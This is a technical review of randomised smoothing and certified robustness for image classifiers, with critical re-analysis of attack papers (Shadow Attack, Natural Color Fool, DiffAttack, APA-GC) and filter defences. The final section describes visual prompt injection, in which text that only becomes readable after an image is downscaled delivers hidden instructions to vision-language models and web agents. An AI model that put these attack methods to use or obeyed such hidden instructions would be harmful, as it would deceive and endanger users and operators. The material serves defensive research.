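Let $p_A$ be the probability of the most common label and $p_B$ the probability of the runner-up. Cohen and colleagues prove that $g(x+\delta)=g(x)$ for every change $\delta$ with an L2 length below

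$$R=\frac{\sigma}{2}\Big(\Phi^{-1}(p_A)-\Phi^{-1}(p_B)\Big)$$

The function $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. It turns a probability into a number of standard deviations, so 0.5 becomes 0, 0.9 becomes 1.28 and 0.1 becomes −1.28.

Suppose $\sigma$ is 0.5 and the base classifier labels at least 90% of the noisy copies "cat". All the other labels together get at most 10%, so $p_B$ is at most 0.1, and $R$ is 0.25 × (1.28 + 1.28), or about 0.64. If we also knew that no other label got more than 5%, $R$ would rise to 0.73. The noise is far larger than the changes it protects against. In a 224×224 colour image, it has an L2 length of about 194, some 300 times the radius of 0.64.

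### Why the guarantee holds

When an attacker adds $\delta$ to the image, the distribution of its noisy copies shifts by $\delta$. If $\delta$ is short compared with $\sigma$, the old and new distributions overlap heavily, so the base classifier receives much the same images and its votes can't change much.

The proof works out the largest possible shift. In the simplest case there are two labels, and 90% of the votes go to "cat". The attacker does best if the "dog" region lies exactly where the cloud is heading. Cohen and colleagues show that the worst base classifier has a flat boundary at right angles to $\delta$ and labels everything beyond it "dog". (The argument uses the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a standard result about telling two distributions apart.) With this classifier, the share of "cat" votes after the change is

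$$\Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_A)-\frac{\lVert\delta\rVert_2}{\sigma}\right)$$

With a $\sigma$ of 0.5, a change of length 0.3 reduces the "cat" share from 90% to 75%. A change of 0.5 reduces it to 61%, and a change of 0.64 reduces it to 50%, at which point "cat" loses its majority.

A real network has much more complicated boundaries, but it can't do worse than this worst case. The theorem therefore holds for any base classifier, including a network of any size or one with a filter or denoiser. Cohen and colleagues also prove that no formula using only the vote shares can do better, because for any change longer than $R$, some base classifier with the same shares has a smoothed label that would flip.

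An image with a small radius isn't necessarily easy to attack. They also construct a base classifier whose smoothed version gives the same answer for every possible image, yet the formula gives one of those images a radius as close to zero as they like.

### Sampling, confidence bounds and abstention

Nobody can calculate the exact vote shares for a neural network, so Cohen and colleagues estimate them from random samples. Their prediction procedure returns a label without a radius:

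1. Classify $n$ noisy copies and find the two most common labels.
2. Test whether a fair coin could plausibly have produced their two counts.
3. Return the top label if the test's p-value is at most $\alpha$, and otherwise abstain.

If $\alpha$ is 0.001 and the votes from 100 copies all go to two labels, the smoothed classifier answers when the split is 67–33 but abstains when it is 66–34. The chance that it returns a label other than $g(x)$ is at most $\alpha$.

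The certification procedure also returns a radius:

1. Classify a small number of noisy copies (100 in the paper) and note the most common label.
2. Classify a much larger fresh set (100,000) and count how many get that label.
3. Calculate a lower confidence bound $\underline{p_A}$ on the label's true share, using the Clopper–Pearson method.
4. If $\underline{p_A}$ is above one half, return the label and the radius $R=\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(\underline{p_A})$. Otherwise abstain.

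The second set must be fresh because picking the winner and estimating its share from the same votes would bias the estimate upwards. The radius formula is shorter than the one in the theorem because it assigns all remaining votes to a single runner-up. The paper sets $\alpha$ to 0.001, so each radius has at most a 0.1% chance of being too large.

With fewer copies, a larger share has to agree to reach the same lower bound. For a lower bound of 0.9, as in the cat example, about 90,300 of 100,000 copies have to agree, compared with 99 of 100.

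Even a unanimous vote leaves some doubt, which puts a ceiling on the radius:

$$R_{\max}=\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}\big(\alpha^{1/n}\big)$$

For an $\alpha$ of 0.001, the largest possible radius is 1.50$\sigma$ with 100 copies and 3.81$\sigma$ with 100,000, so using a thousand times as many copies makes it only about two and a half times as large. Certifying one ImageNet photo took Cohen and colleagues 110 seconds, compared with 0.15 seconds for a prediction from 100 copies.

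### Training the base classifier on noise

The theorem holds for any base classifier, but the method is useful only if the classifier can recognise very noisy photographs. A network trained on ordinary photos may mislabel them, so Cohen and colleagues added noise to the training images, with the same $\sigma$ as in the vote. Training with a different amount of noise lowered certified accuracy, and too little noise seemed worse than too much.

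A classifier that handles the noise poorly can still produce large certified radii. If it labels every noisy image "jellyfish", the vote is always unanimous and every image gets the maximum radius.

### Certified accuracy on ImageNet

Certified accuracy avoids this problem by counting only correct labels. If the procedure returns the label $\hat{c}_i$ and the radius $R_i$ for image $i$, then

$$\text{certified accuracy at } r=\frac{\#\{i:\hat{c}_i=y_i \text{ and } R_i\ge r\}}{N}$$

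An abstention counts against the classifier. Apart from the small chance of a wrong certificate, this is a lower bound on robust accuracy for changes shorter than $r$. With a ResNet-50 as the base classifier, Cohen and colleagues got these results on ImageNet:

| Noise | $r$ = 0 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 | 2.5 | 3.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $\sigma$ = 0.25 | 67% | 49% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
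| $\sigma$ = 0.50 | 57% | 46% | 37% | 29% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| $\sigma$ = 1.00 | 44% | 38% | 33% | 26% | 19% | 15% | 12% |

More noise allows larger radii but makes the classifier wrong more often. The zeros appear where the radius exceeds the ceiling, which is 0.95 in the top row and 1.91 in the middle row. The paper's summary table pairs the 19% at radius 2.0 with a $\sigma$ of 0.50, which must be a mistake. The test used only 500 photographs, so the percentages have a margin of error of up to about 4 points.

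SmoothAdv, a later method, improves the base classifier by training it on adversarial images made for the smoothed classifier. On the small images of CIFAR-10, it reached 54.4% certified accuracy at a radius of 0.5, according to *Certified Robustness from Approximate Gaussian Mixture Structures in Pretrained Latent Spaces* (2026), compared with 43% for Cohen and colleagues.

Other researchers put a diffusion model in front of the classifier to clean up each noisy copy before the vote. This resembles DiffPure, but the theorem applies here because the denoiser counts as part of $f$. *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (2025) explains a weakness of this approach at larger radii, where the diffusion model misestimates the noise and produces images unlike the classifier's training images. *Adaptive Diffusion Denoised Smoothing* (2025) instead starts from pure noise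 and guides the diffusion model towards the input over several steps. Such methods can be very slow. In the 2026 comparison, the diffusion method DensePure took about 36 minutes per ImageNet photo.

*Towards Strong Certified Defense with Universal Asymmetric Randomization* (2025) reports much higher certified accuracy on ImageNet by using noise that varies between pixels: 62% at a radius of 0.5, 58% at 1.0, 50% at 2.0 and 43% at 3.0. Its accuracy at radius zero (65%) is about the same as in 2019. Comparisons with the earlier figures need some care because Cohen and colleagues' proof assumes that the noise settings stay the same when the attacker changes the image. A method that tailored the noise to each image would need a further argument.

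Results for different norms are easy to confuse. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) speeds up certification nearly tenfold and raises certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 69.8% to 86.1% at an L1 radius of 0.5 (the L1 norm is the sum of the absolute changes). A change's L1 length is never smaller than its L2 length, so this radius covers fewer changes than an L2 radius of 0.5.

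*LipNeXt* (2026), which proposes a certified method without random sampling, objects that smoothing needs thousands or tens of thousands of forward passes per image and can still issue a false certificate. It argues that even a false-certificate rate below 0.1% is too high for security-critical uses. The amount of computation is a serious problem, but for most tests of adversarial images, a 0.1% error rate matters much less than the certified radius.

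### Most attacks are outside the guarantee

A 224×224 colour image has 224 × 224 × 3 = 150,528 values. If an attacker changes every one of them by $k$ steps out of 255, the L2 length of the change is

$$\frac{k}{255}\sqrt{150{,}528}\approx 1.52\,k$$

| Change to every value | L2 length |
|---|---|
| 1/255 | 1.5 |
| 2/255 | 3.0 |
| 8/255 | 12.2 |
| 16/255 | 24.3 |

Attacks on vision-language models commonly limit the change to 16/255 per value. A change of that size at every value has length 24.3, and certifying it with 100,000 copies would require a $\sigma$ of at least 6.4, more than six times the whole range from black to white. Even a change of 2/255 at every value, which few people would notice, is just outside the largest radius in Cohen and colleagues' table, and they certified only 12% of photos at that radius.

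Many attacks use less than the full limit. *AdvAD*, which describes an attack that spreads very faint changes over many small steps, gives average L2 lengths for attacks on an ordinary ResNet-50:

| Attack | Kind of change | Average L2 length |
|---|---|---|
| AdvAD | Faint change to pixel values | 1.06 |
| SSAH | Change to fine detail only | 2.65 |
| AdvDrop | Removal of fine detail | 3.17 |
| PGD | Up to 8/255 per value | 8.17 |
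| DiffAttack | Edit by a diffusion model | 30.51 |
| NCF | Colour change | 75.16 |

This DiffAttack is unrelated to the attack of the same name on diffusion purification. The paper also describes AdvAD-X, whose changes to the image have an average length of 0.34. AdvAD-X works only if the attacker can feed unrounded numbers directly into the model, because saving the picture as an ordinary 8-bit image erases changes that small.

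Higher resolution doesn't help much. Cohen and colleagues show that doubling an image's width and height can double the certified radius, because a classifier that averages each 2×2 block of pixels can tolerate twice the noise. But the L2 length of a change of 2/255 to every pixel value also doubles, so the change stays outside the guarantee.

An attack outside the radius may still fail. The theorem gives no information about such changes, so researchers have to test them.

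### Testing an adversarial image

Each test image can have three outcomes: the smoothed classifier returns the original label, returns a wrong label or abstains. A single success rate hides the difference between the last two. Cohen and colleagues' results for clean ImageNet photos, with a $\sigma$ of 0.25, show how much this can matter:

| Noisy copies | Correct label | Wrong label | Abstention |
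|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 65% | 23% | 12% |
| 1,000 | 68% | 28% | 4% |
| 10,000 | 69% | 30% | 1% |

With 100 copies, an attack that changes nothing would have a success rate of 23% if only wrong labels count, and 35% if abstentions count too. Either rule is defensible, because an abstention doesn't give the attacker a false label but does deny the user an answer. Cohen and colleagues note that an attacker can cause frequent abstentions by pushing the vote close to a tie. Such abstentions can occur even inside the radius where $g$ itself is provably constant.

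The number of copies therefore belongs in the results, along with $\sigma$, $\alpha$ and whether the base model trained on noise. If a paper reports certified accuracy as well, it should fix the radius in advance. As *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (2026) points out, certification comes down to a yes-or-no decision at a chosen radius. (Models that answer in text need some way to decide which answers count as the same vote. *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models* (2025) applies smoothing to such models.)

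The smoothing test in *AdvAD* is a useful example because it includes a clean control. The researchers made untargeted adversarial images using only the base model, then classified each with 100 rounds of noise. The figures are attack success rates, and the first row shows how often the unaltered images failed:

| | $\sigma$ = 0.25 | $\sigma$ = 0.50 | $\sigma$ = 1.00 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean images | 17.3% | 30.3% | 46.8% |
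| SSAH | 21.8% | 32.4% | 46.9% |
| AdvDrop | 25.2% | 33.5% | 48.7% |
| AdvAD | 28.2% | 36.8% | 50.4% |

The error rate on AdvAD images rises with the noise level, but the rate on clean images (first row) rises faster, so the gap shrinks from 10.9 percentage points to 6.5 and then 3.6. If every image misclassified when clean was also misclassified when attacked, AdvAD caused errors on about 13% of the remaining images at the lowest noise level and 7% at the highest, compared with a 99.7% success rate against an undefended ResNet-50. At the highest noise level, the error rate on SSAH images was only 0.1 points above the rate on clean images.

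The main text doesn't specify how the researchers counted abstentions or whether they trained the base models on noise. They probably did train them on noise, since a network trained only on clean photos would be unlikely to label half the images correctly at a $\sigma$ of 1.00. The average length of AdvAD's changes also differs between the columns (2.41, 2.51 and 2.08), which suggests a separate base model for each noise level. The caption calls $\sigma$ the variance of the noise, but it is presumably the standard deviation, as in Cohen and colleagues' work. If it were the variance, the noise in the first column would be twice as strong.

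At the lowest noise level, with 100 copies and an $\alpha$ of 0.001, smoothing can certify a radius of at most 0.375. AdvAD's average change is 2.41, far beyond that limit. The smoothed classifier still kept the right label on up to 72% of AdvAD's images, so smoothing can stop many attacks that its guarantee doesn't cover.

Randomised smoothing may not stop attacks designed to beat it. This test was static, meaning the images were not adapted to the defence. An adaptive attacker would use expectation over transformation (EOT), and Cohen and colleagues tested their own classifier with an attack of this kind.

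*AdvAD* also reports a test of denoised smoothing, which denoises each noisy copy before classifying it, but this time without a control result on unattacked images. Four attacks succeeded between 28.0% and 30.1% of the time. AdvAD-X, which barely changes the images, succeeded 27.6% of the time, so most of these "successes" are probably images the defence would have misclassified without any attack.

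### When the wrong label has a certificate

A certificate shows that nearby images get the same label as the input image. If the input is already adversarial, the certificate certifies the wrong label. *Breaking certified defenses* (Ghiasi, Shafahi and Goldstein, 2020) introduced the Shadow Attack to exploit this.

An ordinary attack often stops just past the boundary between two classes, where the vote is close and the radius is small. A service could treat a small radius as a warning. The Shadow Attack instead searches for an image surrounded by others with the same wrong label, by lowering the average error for that label over 400 noisy copies. It doesn't hold the L2 length of the change to a small limit, but it penalises changes that are rough, strong overall or different in the red, green and blue channels. The resulting change tends to look like soft shading. In one example, the smoothed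 classifier labelled a black swan as a hook.

On every image where the smoothed classifier hadn't abstained, the less restricted version of the attack found an adversarial image. Ghiasi and colleagues then compared the average certified radii:

| Dataset | $\sigma$ | Natural images | Shadow Attack images |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.12 | 0.14 | 0.22 |
| | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.35 |
| | 0.50 | 0.47 | 0.65 |
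| | 1.00 | 0.78 | 0.85 |
| ImageNet | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.31 |
| | 0.50 | 0.61 | 0.38 |
| | 1.00 | 1.04 | 0.64 |

Ghiasi and colleagues write that their images get larger radii on average than natural ones, which is true for CIFAR-10. On ImageNet it is true only at the lowest noise level, where the difference is tiny. They may have underestimated the attack on ImageNet, since they tried only ten of the 999 possible target classes to save computation. Even the smaller radii are far from zero, so a service couldn't reliably pick out the attacked images by their radius.

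The Shadow Attack is consistent with the theorem. Two certified regions with different labels can't overlap, so the distance between the original and the attacked image must be at least the sum of their radii. For a CIFAR-10 photo with a radius of 0.47 and an attacked version with a radius of 0.65, the minimum is 1.12, equivalent to changing every pixel value by about 5 steps out of 255. On ImageNet, with radii of 0.61 and 0.38, it's equivalent to less than one step per pixel value. This minimum distance therefore doesn't force the attacker to make a visible change. The Shadow Attack's changes are larger than the minimum. Ghiasi and colleagues claim that these changes are hard to see, and support the claim with sample images rather than a test on viewers.

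Ghiasi and colleagues found the same problem in CROWN-IBP, which doesn't use smoothing. It certifies labels against L-infinity changes by tracking the largest possible effect of a change through each layer of the network. At a limit of 8/255 on CIFAR-10, it certified the right label for about 28% of natural images and a wrong label for about 33% of attacked ones.

In *Certified but Fooled! Breaking Certified Defences with Ghost Certificates*, Vo, Haq and colleagues (2025) asked whether an attacker could get the same effect with much subtler changes. By concentrating on particular regions of the image, they produced imperceptibly altered ImageNet examples with larger radii for the wrong label than for the original class.

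Certificates can also help an attacker search, because a published radius rules out every shorter change. Cullen, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Et Tu Certifications*, used this information to find the smallest adversarial change 74% more often than comparable attacks, and reduced the median length of the changes by more than 10%. A service could make this harder by not publishing the radius.

*Provably Robust Adversarial Examples* (Dimitrov, Singh and colleagues, 2020) measures an attack's strength by the certified radius around a wrongly labelled image, which it calls $R_{\text{adv}}$. If the smoothed classifier gives the adversarial image $\tilde{x}$ a wrong label, the researcher runs the certification procedure on $\tilde{x}$ and records the radius. Any further change smaller than $R_{\text{adv}}$ leaves the wrong label in place. The radius is useful because two attacks can have the same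 success rate even though a slight disturbance would correct the label on one attack's images but not on the other's.

Dimitrov and colleagues tested PARADE, a method that finds a region of images that all provably fool the undefended network. They took an image from the middle of each region and gave it to a smoothed version of the network. On average, this image's $R_{\text{adv}}$ was two to six times that of the individual PGD images used to find the region, even though PARADE took no account of the smoothing.

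The researchers ran the comparison on the first 100 test images of MNIST and CIFAR-10, leaving out those they judged robust to attack. PARADE depends on verification software that didn't scale to ImageNet, but $R_{\text{adv}}$ needs only the certification procedure, so it can also be calculated for ImageNet attacks.

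## Colour changes and generated edits tested against several defences

Randomised smoothing certifies a prediction only for changes within a certain radius of the original image, and colour changes and edits by diffusion models are far larger than that. A filter doesn't depend on a radius, so it might still undo them. Four attack papers from 2022 to 2025 tested this on up to twelve defences each, and most of the edits survived most of the filters.

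All four tests were static and untargeted. The attacker makes the images using one network (the source model), and the tester usually shows them to a different one (the target model).

### Why a filter may leave the edit intact

Like non-local means, a blur cancels only errors that differ between pixels, and a colour change shifts all pixels of the same colour in the same way. The attack in Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Natural Color Fool*, for example, applies one formula to the whole image. If $u$ is a pixel's colour (three numbers), the new colour is $Tu+b$, with the same matrix $T$ and shift $b$ everywhere. A blur replaces each pixel with a weighted average of the pixels around it, using weights $w_q$ that add up to 1. Blurring the recoloured image therefore gives

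$$\sum_q w_q\,(Tu_q+b)\;=\;T\Big(\sum_q w_q u_q\Big)+b.$$

The right-hand side is the blurred original with the new colours, so the blur has removed none of the colour change.

Rounding colour values doesn't help much either. If an attacker lowers the red value of a car by 60 steps out of 255, reducing the image to 4 bits per channel changes that difference to 51 or 68. JPEG at quality 75 preserves the average brightness of each 8×8-pixel block to about the nearest step.

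Edits by a diffusion model pose a different problem for DiffPure. It redraws an image to look more like an ordinary photograph, but the edited image already looks like one. Adversarial training can also fall short, because the network is usually trained on small pixel changes and may learn to resist only those.

Xia, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial-Guided Diffusion for Multimodal LLM Attacks*, link an attack's survival to the image frequencies it alters. Most pixel attacks put their signal in fine detail, which a smoothing filter removes. Their own attack, which aims to make a vision-language model give a chosen answer, spreads the signal across coarse and fine detail, so the filter should remove only part of it.

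The results partly support this. On the model UniDiffuser, JPEG compression lowered the new attack's success rate only from 95.4% to 92.1%, while the rate for an attack confined to small pixel changes fell from 90.7% to 38.1%. But randomly resizing the image and padding its edges cut the new attack's success rate to 57.5%. That defence mainly moves the picture around, so the attack must also depend on where its signal is in the image.

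### The usual panel

| Defence | What it does |
|---|---|
| JPEG | Recompresses the image and rounds away fine detail |
| Bit-depth reduction | Rounds each colour value to one of a few levels |
| Greyscale | Removes the colour |
| Random resizing and padding (R&P) | Changes the image's size slightly and adds a border of random width |
| ComDefend | Compresses and rebuilds the image with a neural network |
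| HGD | Denoises the image with a network trained to restore what the classifier detects in it |
| NRP | Removes perturbations with a network that generates its own training signal |
| NIPS-r3 | The third-placed defence from the 2017 competition |
| Randomised smoothing | Takes a vote over noisy copies |
| DiffPure | Adds noise and has a diffusion model remove it |
| Adversarially trained models | Learn from adversarial images during training |

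A filter passes its output to a classifier, and the papers don't always use the same classifier for every filter. HGD, R&P and NIPS-r3 often run with the classifiers from their original publications. Comparing success rates before and after a defence is fair only if both were measured on the same classifier.

### Natural Color Fool

Yuan and colleagues recoloured 1,000 ImageNet-style photographs with colour combinations found in real pictures. They chose the colours using Inception-v3, which mislabelled 83.8% of the recoloured images. The paper tests four of the filters with VGG-19 as the target and also gives VGG-19's results without a filter, so the two can be compared.

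The paper reports clean errors too, which allows a rough correction. If the model gets a share $e$ of clean images wrong and a share $a$ of attacked ones, then at most $e$ of those errors can be on images it would have missed anyway. Among the images it recognises when clean, the attack must therefore fool at least

$$\frac{a-e}{1-e}.$$

Unlike retention, this minimum doesn't require a record for each image.

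| Filter in front of VGG-19 | Clean images wrong | Recoloured images wrong | Minimum share fooled |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 11.4% | 57.7% | 52% |
| JPEG | 17.4% | 62.6% | 55% |
| NRP | 16.8% | 66.2% | 59% |
| ComDefend | 28.2% | 73.5% | 63% |
| Greyscale | 26.7% | 37.9% | 15% |

Three of the four filters raised the attack's success rate. Much of the increase is damage that the filters also do to clean photographs, although Yuan and colleagues conclude that the filters help the attack. ComDefend raised the error rate by 15.8 percentage points on recoloured images and 16.8 on clean ones, and JPEG raised it by 4.9 and 6.0 points. Only NRP raised it more on recoloured images (8.5 points) than on clean ones (5.4).

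The filters may still have made the attack more effective, because the minimum in the last column also rises. Yuan and colleagues examined a filtered photo of a great egret to see why. JPEG and NRP had smudged the feathers and ComDefend had added repeating patterns, but the false colours remained. With less detail identifying the bird as an egret, the colours could more easily mislead the classifier. This explanation is plausible but rests on one example.

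Greyscale was the only one of the four defences that helped, as you'd expect of a filter that removes colour. It nearly eliminated the effect of cAdv, an older recolouring attack. With greyscale applied, VGG-19 misclassified 27.8% of cAdv images and 26.7% of clean photos. However, greyscale also raised the error rate on clean photos by 15 percentage points. Natural Color Fool was more effective than cAdv against greyscale, presumably because it changes brightness as well as hue.

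HGD and R&P look even stronger, since the attack succeeded against them only 23.5% and 26.0% of the time. But Yuan and colleagues tested each defence with its original classifier, and these misclassified only 2.0% and 2.4% of clean images. The paper doesn't report how those classifiers perform without the defences, so some of the apparent protection may come from better classifiers.

The networks with built-in feature denoising did poorly on the recoloured images, though they had done well against pixel attacks in 2018. One of them mislabelled 60.1% of the recoloured images and 19.8% of the clean ones, so recolouring caused errors on at least half of the photos it had labelled correctly.

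### DiffAttack

In *Diffusion Models for Imperceptible and Transferable Adversarial Attack*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2023) used the image generator Stable Diffusion to redraw each photograph with changes that mislead a classifier. They named the method DiffAttack and expected its images to survive purification because they have already been through a diffusion model's denoising.

The source model was again Inception-v3. Chen and colleagues kept it as the target for NRP and DiffPure, so those two columns show the effect of the filter alone. They report accuracy, so lower numbers mean a more successful attack:

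| Attack | No filter | NRP | DiffPure |
|---|---|---|---|
| DiffAttack | 13.9% | 16.2% | 27.8% |
| Natural Color Fool | 17.4% | 28.4% | 32.2% |
| PI-FGSM (bounded pixel changes) | 0% | 7.7% | 21.5% |
| MI-FGSM (bounded pixel changes) | 0% | 5.9% | 38.4% |

DiffAttack's attack success rate fell from 86.1% to 83.8% with NRP and to 72.2% with DiffPure. As Chen and colleagues emphasise, its results changed less than those of any other attack they tested, but PI-FGSM, an ordinary pixel attack, left the classifier less accurate with both defences. PI-FGSM also damaged the pictures more visibly, so DiffAttack may still be the better choice for an attacker who wants to avoid notice.

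The table does not give error rates for clean photos passed through the filters, and this matters most for DiffPure. Without a filter, Inception-v3 got 19.5% of the clean photos wrong, so DiffAttack fooled it on at least 83% of the ones it recognised. If DiffPure raised the clean error to, say, 30%, DiffAttack would have fooled the model on at least 60% of the photos it still recognised after filtering. The real clean error could be higher or lower than 30%.

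Chen and colleagues tested the other defences on different target models, so there is no figure for attack performance without the defence. PerC-AL, one of the rival attacks they tested, can serve as a rough clean control because its changes are so faint that they hardly affect any network except the source model. Across ten other undefended networks, it lowered accuracy by less than a percentage point on average.

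With randomised smoothing, accuracy was 74.2% on PerC-AL's images, 52.8% on DiffAttack's and 29.0% on Natural Color Fool's. If 74% is close to the clean accuracy, Natural Color Fool's recolouring still lowered accuracy about twice as much as DiffAttack did. That makes sense, since averaging over random noise doesn't restore an image's original colours.

### The preference-alignment attack and its clean row

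Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Diffusion-based Unrestricted Adversarial Attacks via Adversary Preferences Alignment*, also edit photographs with Stable Diffusion. Their method first trains the generator to reproduce the photo faithfully, then to mislead a classifier. The stronger version, APA-GC, fooled its source model, the vision transformer ViT-B, on 98.4% of images.

The paper tests APA-GC on twelve defences and includes a row for clean images. According to the paper, the filters ran in front of Inc-v3-ens3, an adversarially trained Inception-v3. Inc-v3-ens3 also has its own column, which is the right baseline for measuring the filters' effect. The ordinary Inception-v3 used elsewhere in the paper is a different network, and APA-GC fooled it slightly more often (74.8%, against 72.5% for Inc-v3-ens3).

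The table shows how often Inc-v3-ens3 was wrong, with the minimum share fooled in brackets:

| Images | No filter | Bit-depth reduction | DiffPure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 6.8% | 17.6% | 15.4% |
| tAdv (texture change) | 17.7% (12%) | 29.6% (15%) | 21.2% (7%) |
| DiffPGD-MI (pixel noise, then redrawn) | 32.1% (27%) | 38.8% (26%) | 27.4% (14%) |
| Natural Color Fool | 27.4% (22%) | 43.9% (32%) | 39.6% (29%) |
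| APA-GC | 72.5% (70%) | 74.3% (69%) | 71.2% (66%) |

Even without an attack, 17.6% of images would have been misclassified behind bit-depth reduction and 15.4% behind DiffPure. These errors could account for up to a quarter of APA-GC's apparent success and nearly three-quarters of tAdv's errors behind DiffPure. DiffPure seems to raise tAdv's success rate from 17.7% to 21.2%, but the minimum attributable to the attack falls from 12% to 7%, so DiffPure probably removed part of the attack while adding errors of its own.

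The correction also changes the direction of the result for APA-GC: under bit-depth reduction, its raw success rate rises slightly but the corrected minimum falls slightly. Both changes are small, and JPEG had no effect that we can detect (72.4% on APA-GC's images and 6.2% on clean ones). Filtering again appears to help Natural Color Fool, even after the correction.

HGD, R&P and NIPS-r3 have clean errors of 1.2%, 1.8% and 3.2%, well below the 6.8% for Inc-v3-ens3 without a filter. A filter rarely improves a classifier that much on clean photographs, so Jiang and colleagues probably used those defences' own classifiers. If so, there are no success rates for the same classifiers without the defences to compare with APA-GC's 71–74%.

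An adversarially trained vision transformer was the most effective defence. It mislabelled 42.1% of APA-GC's images and 8.4% of clean ones. ACA, an older diffusion attack, fooled it more often, at 51.1%, although APA-GC did much better than ACA against every other defence. So adversarial training on pixel changes can give some protection against edits, and attacks may rank differently against a robust model than against filters.

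### Images generated from a description

*Exploring Semantic-constrained Adversarial Example with Instruction Uncertainty Reduction* (Hu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) starts from a text description instead of a photograph. The generator has to turn a prompt such as "Realistic image of boat, specifically, canoe" into a picture that classifiers get wrong. There is no original image to filter as a control, so the generator also makes an ordinary picture of the same scene, which the researchers call an exemplar.

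They count only the pairs in which the classifier gets the exemplar right. If $x_i^{\text{ex}}$ is the exemplar and $x'_i$ the adversarial picture, then

$$\text{relative ASR}=\frac{\#\{i: x_i^{\text{ex}}\text{ classified correctly and }x'_i\text{ wrongly}\}}{\#\{i: x_i^{\text{ex}}\text{ classified correctly}\}}.$$

This includes the clean control in the success rate, so a researcher who uses that rate to test a filter has to filter both pictures in each pair.

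Hu and colleagues used three ordinary networks as source models, plus a version of one of them that randomly distorts its input. They tested the pictures on six targets, including the source networks. With ViT-B as the source and no defence, the average relative ASR was 69.7%. They then applied JPEG at quality 75 and DiffPure, keeping the same source and target in each comparison, but they show these results only as plots. Both defences lowered the success rate in most cases, by a limited amount. When the source and target were the same network, the success rate with JPEG stayed above 80%.

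DiffPure raised the success rates of two rival attacks, AdvDiff and SD-NAE. Hu and colleagues think these attacks resist DiffPure because both make their images with diffusion models. They also suspect that SD-NAE may change what the picture shows. If a prompt for a canoe produces an image that no longer looks like a canoe, the classifier is right to reject the label, and no filter should restore it.

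### Does the original label still apply?

A perturbation bounded at 8 steps out of 255 rarely changes what a person would call the object, but a large edit can. For example, ImageNet has a class for the Granny Smith, a green apple. If an attacker recolours one red, a classifier that stops labelling it "Granny Smith" hasn't made a mistake. Limiting the attack to realistic colours doesn't prevent this, because red is a natural colour for an apple.

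Coarser labels remove some of the doubtful cases. Hu and colleagues point out that calling a great white shark a tiger shark is a poor example of a successful attack. In a second experiment, they grouped ImageNet's classes into broader ones, such as "fish", and counted an attack as successful only if the model predicted a class outside the original group. With ViT-B as the source model, the attack's relative ASR fell from 69.7% to 55.4%. The new images made for this test differed from their exemplars about as much as the earlier ones did.

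Attack papers usually rely on automatic scores to show that an edit is acceptable. SSIM compares small windows of two images, with 1 meaning identical. For windows $x$ and $y$ with means $\mu$, variances $\sigma^2$ and covariance $\sigma_{xy}$, the formula is

$$\text{SSIM}(x,y)=\frac{(2\mu_x\mu_y+c_1)(2\sigma_{xy}+c_2)}{(\mu_x^2+\mu_y^2+c_1)(\sigma_x^2+\sigma_y^2+c_2)},$$

where $c_1$ and $c_2$ are small constants that prevent division by zero. If an attacker brightens a window from an average of 100 to 150 and leaves the pattern alone, the score is still 0.92. SSIM is therefore a good check on shapes and edges and a poor one on colour.

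LPIPS compares how a neural network responds to the two images, and 0 means identical. It usually follows human judgements of similarity better than pixel differences do, but it doesn't measure whether the object still belongs to its class. CLIP is a model that represents images and text in the same space, so that a photo of a dog lands near the word "dog". In Jiang and colleagues' paper, the CLIP score compares the edited image with the original:

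| Attack | LPIPS (lower is closer) | SSIM (higher is closer) | CLIP score (higher is closer) |
|---|---|---|---|
| cAdv | 0.15 | 0.98 | 0.88 |
| Natural Color Fool | 0.40 | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| APA-GC | 0.23 | 0.69 | 0.83 |

Natural Color Fool's images are closer to the originals by SSIM, APA-GC's are closer by LPIPS, and the two methods have equal CLIP scores. This disagreement makes sense because recolouring keeps the outlines and changes the appearance, while a diffusion model redraws the details. None of these scores has a threshold that marks when an edited image no longer shows the original object.

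Another problem with CLIP scores is that an attack on one image model may also affect CLIP. Hu and colleagues used a version of CLIP built on a vision transformer to score how well each picture matched its prompt. The scores depended on whether the attack's source model was also a vision transformer (p < 0.02), while LPIPS showed no clear dependence on the source model. A CLIP score reported as evidence of unchanged meaning may therefore partly reflect the attack's effect on CLIP.

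Scores for general image quality are even weaker evidence of whether an image still fits its label, because they don't involve the original. One such score predicts how attractive people would find a photo. APA-GC's images averaged 5.39 on it and the untouched photographs 4.99, but an attractive picture of the wrong object would score just as well.

In a more useful control from the same paper, Jiang and colleagues ran the generator without the attack, so that it only reproduced the photographs. The average error across ten networks rose from 6.8% to 7.6%, so redrawing by itself causes few extra mistakes. The control can't rule out that the attack stage changes the object.

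Only people can settle whether an edited image still shows its original class. A researcher could reasonably check this by mixing the edited images with originals, showing them to viewers without the intended labels, and asking what is in each one. The researcher would then drop every "success" for which most viewers no longer chose the original class. Whether an image looks natural is a separate question, since an edit that turns a Granny Smith into a red apple can look natural but no longer show a Granny Smith. Hu and colleagues ran no study with human viewers, so their exemplars and similarity scores support the labels only indirectly.

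### Text that becomes readable when the image shrinks

*Scale-Induced Semantic Shift in Visual Prompt Injection Against VLMs and Web Agents*, the most recent of these defence tests, studies generated images containing text that a vision-language model reports only after software has shrunk the image. A hidden instruction could reach the model this way.

An image counts as a success if the model fails to recover the text at 512×512 but recovers it after the image is downscaled to 64×64. A second language model decides whether each answer contains the text. Under this rule, a filter that hid readable text only at full size could turn a failure into a success.

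On 100 images, the attack succeeded 68 times without a defence. The researchers then tested five generic filters on the same images. The published percentages imply these counts:

| Filter | Successes | Successes lost | Successes gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Area resampling (averages pixels when shrinking) | 67 | 3 | 2 |
| 3×3 median | 67 | 4 | 3 |
| JPEG, then area resampling | 69 | 3 | 4 |
| Gaussian blur | 67 | 4 | 3 |
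| Random masking | 68 | 4 | 4 |

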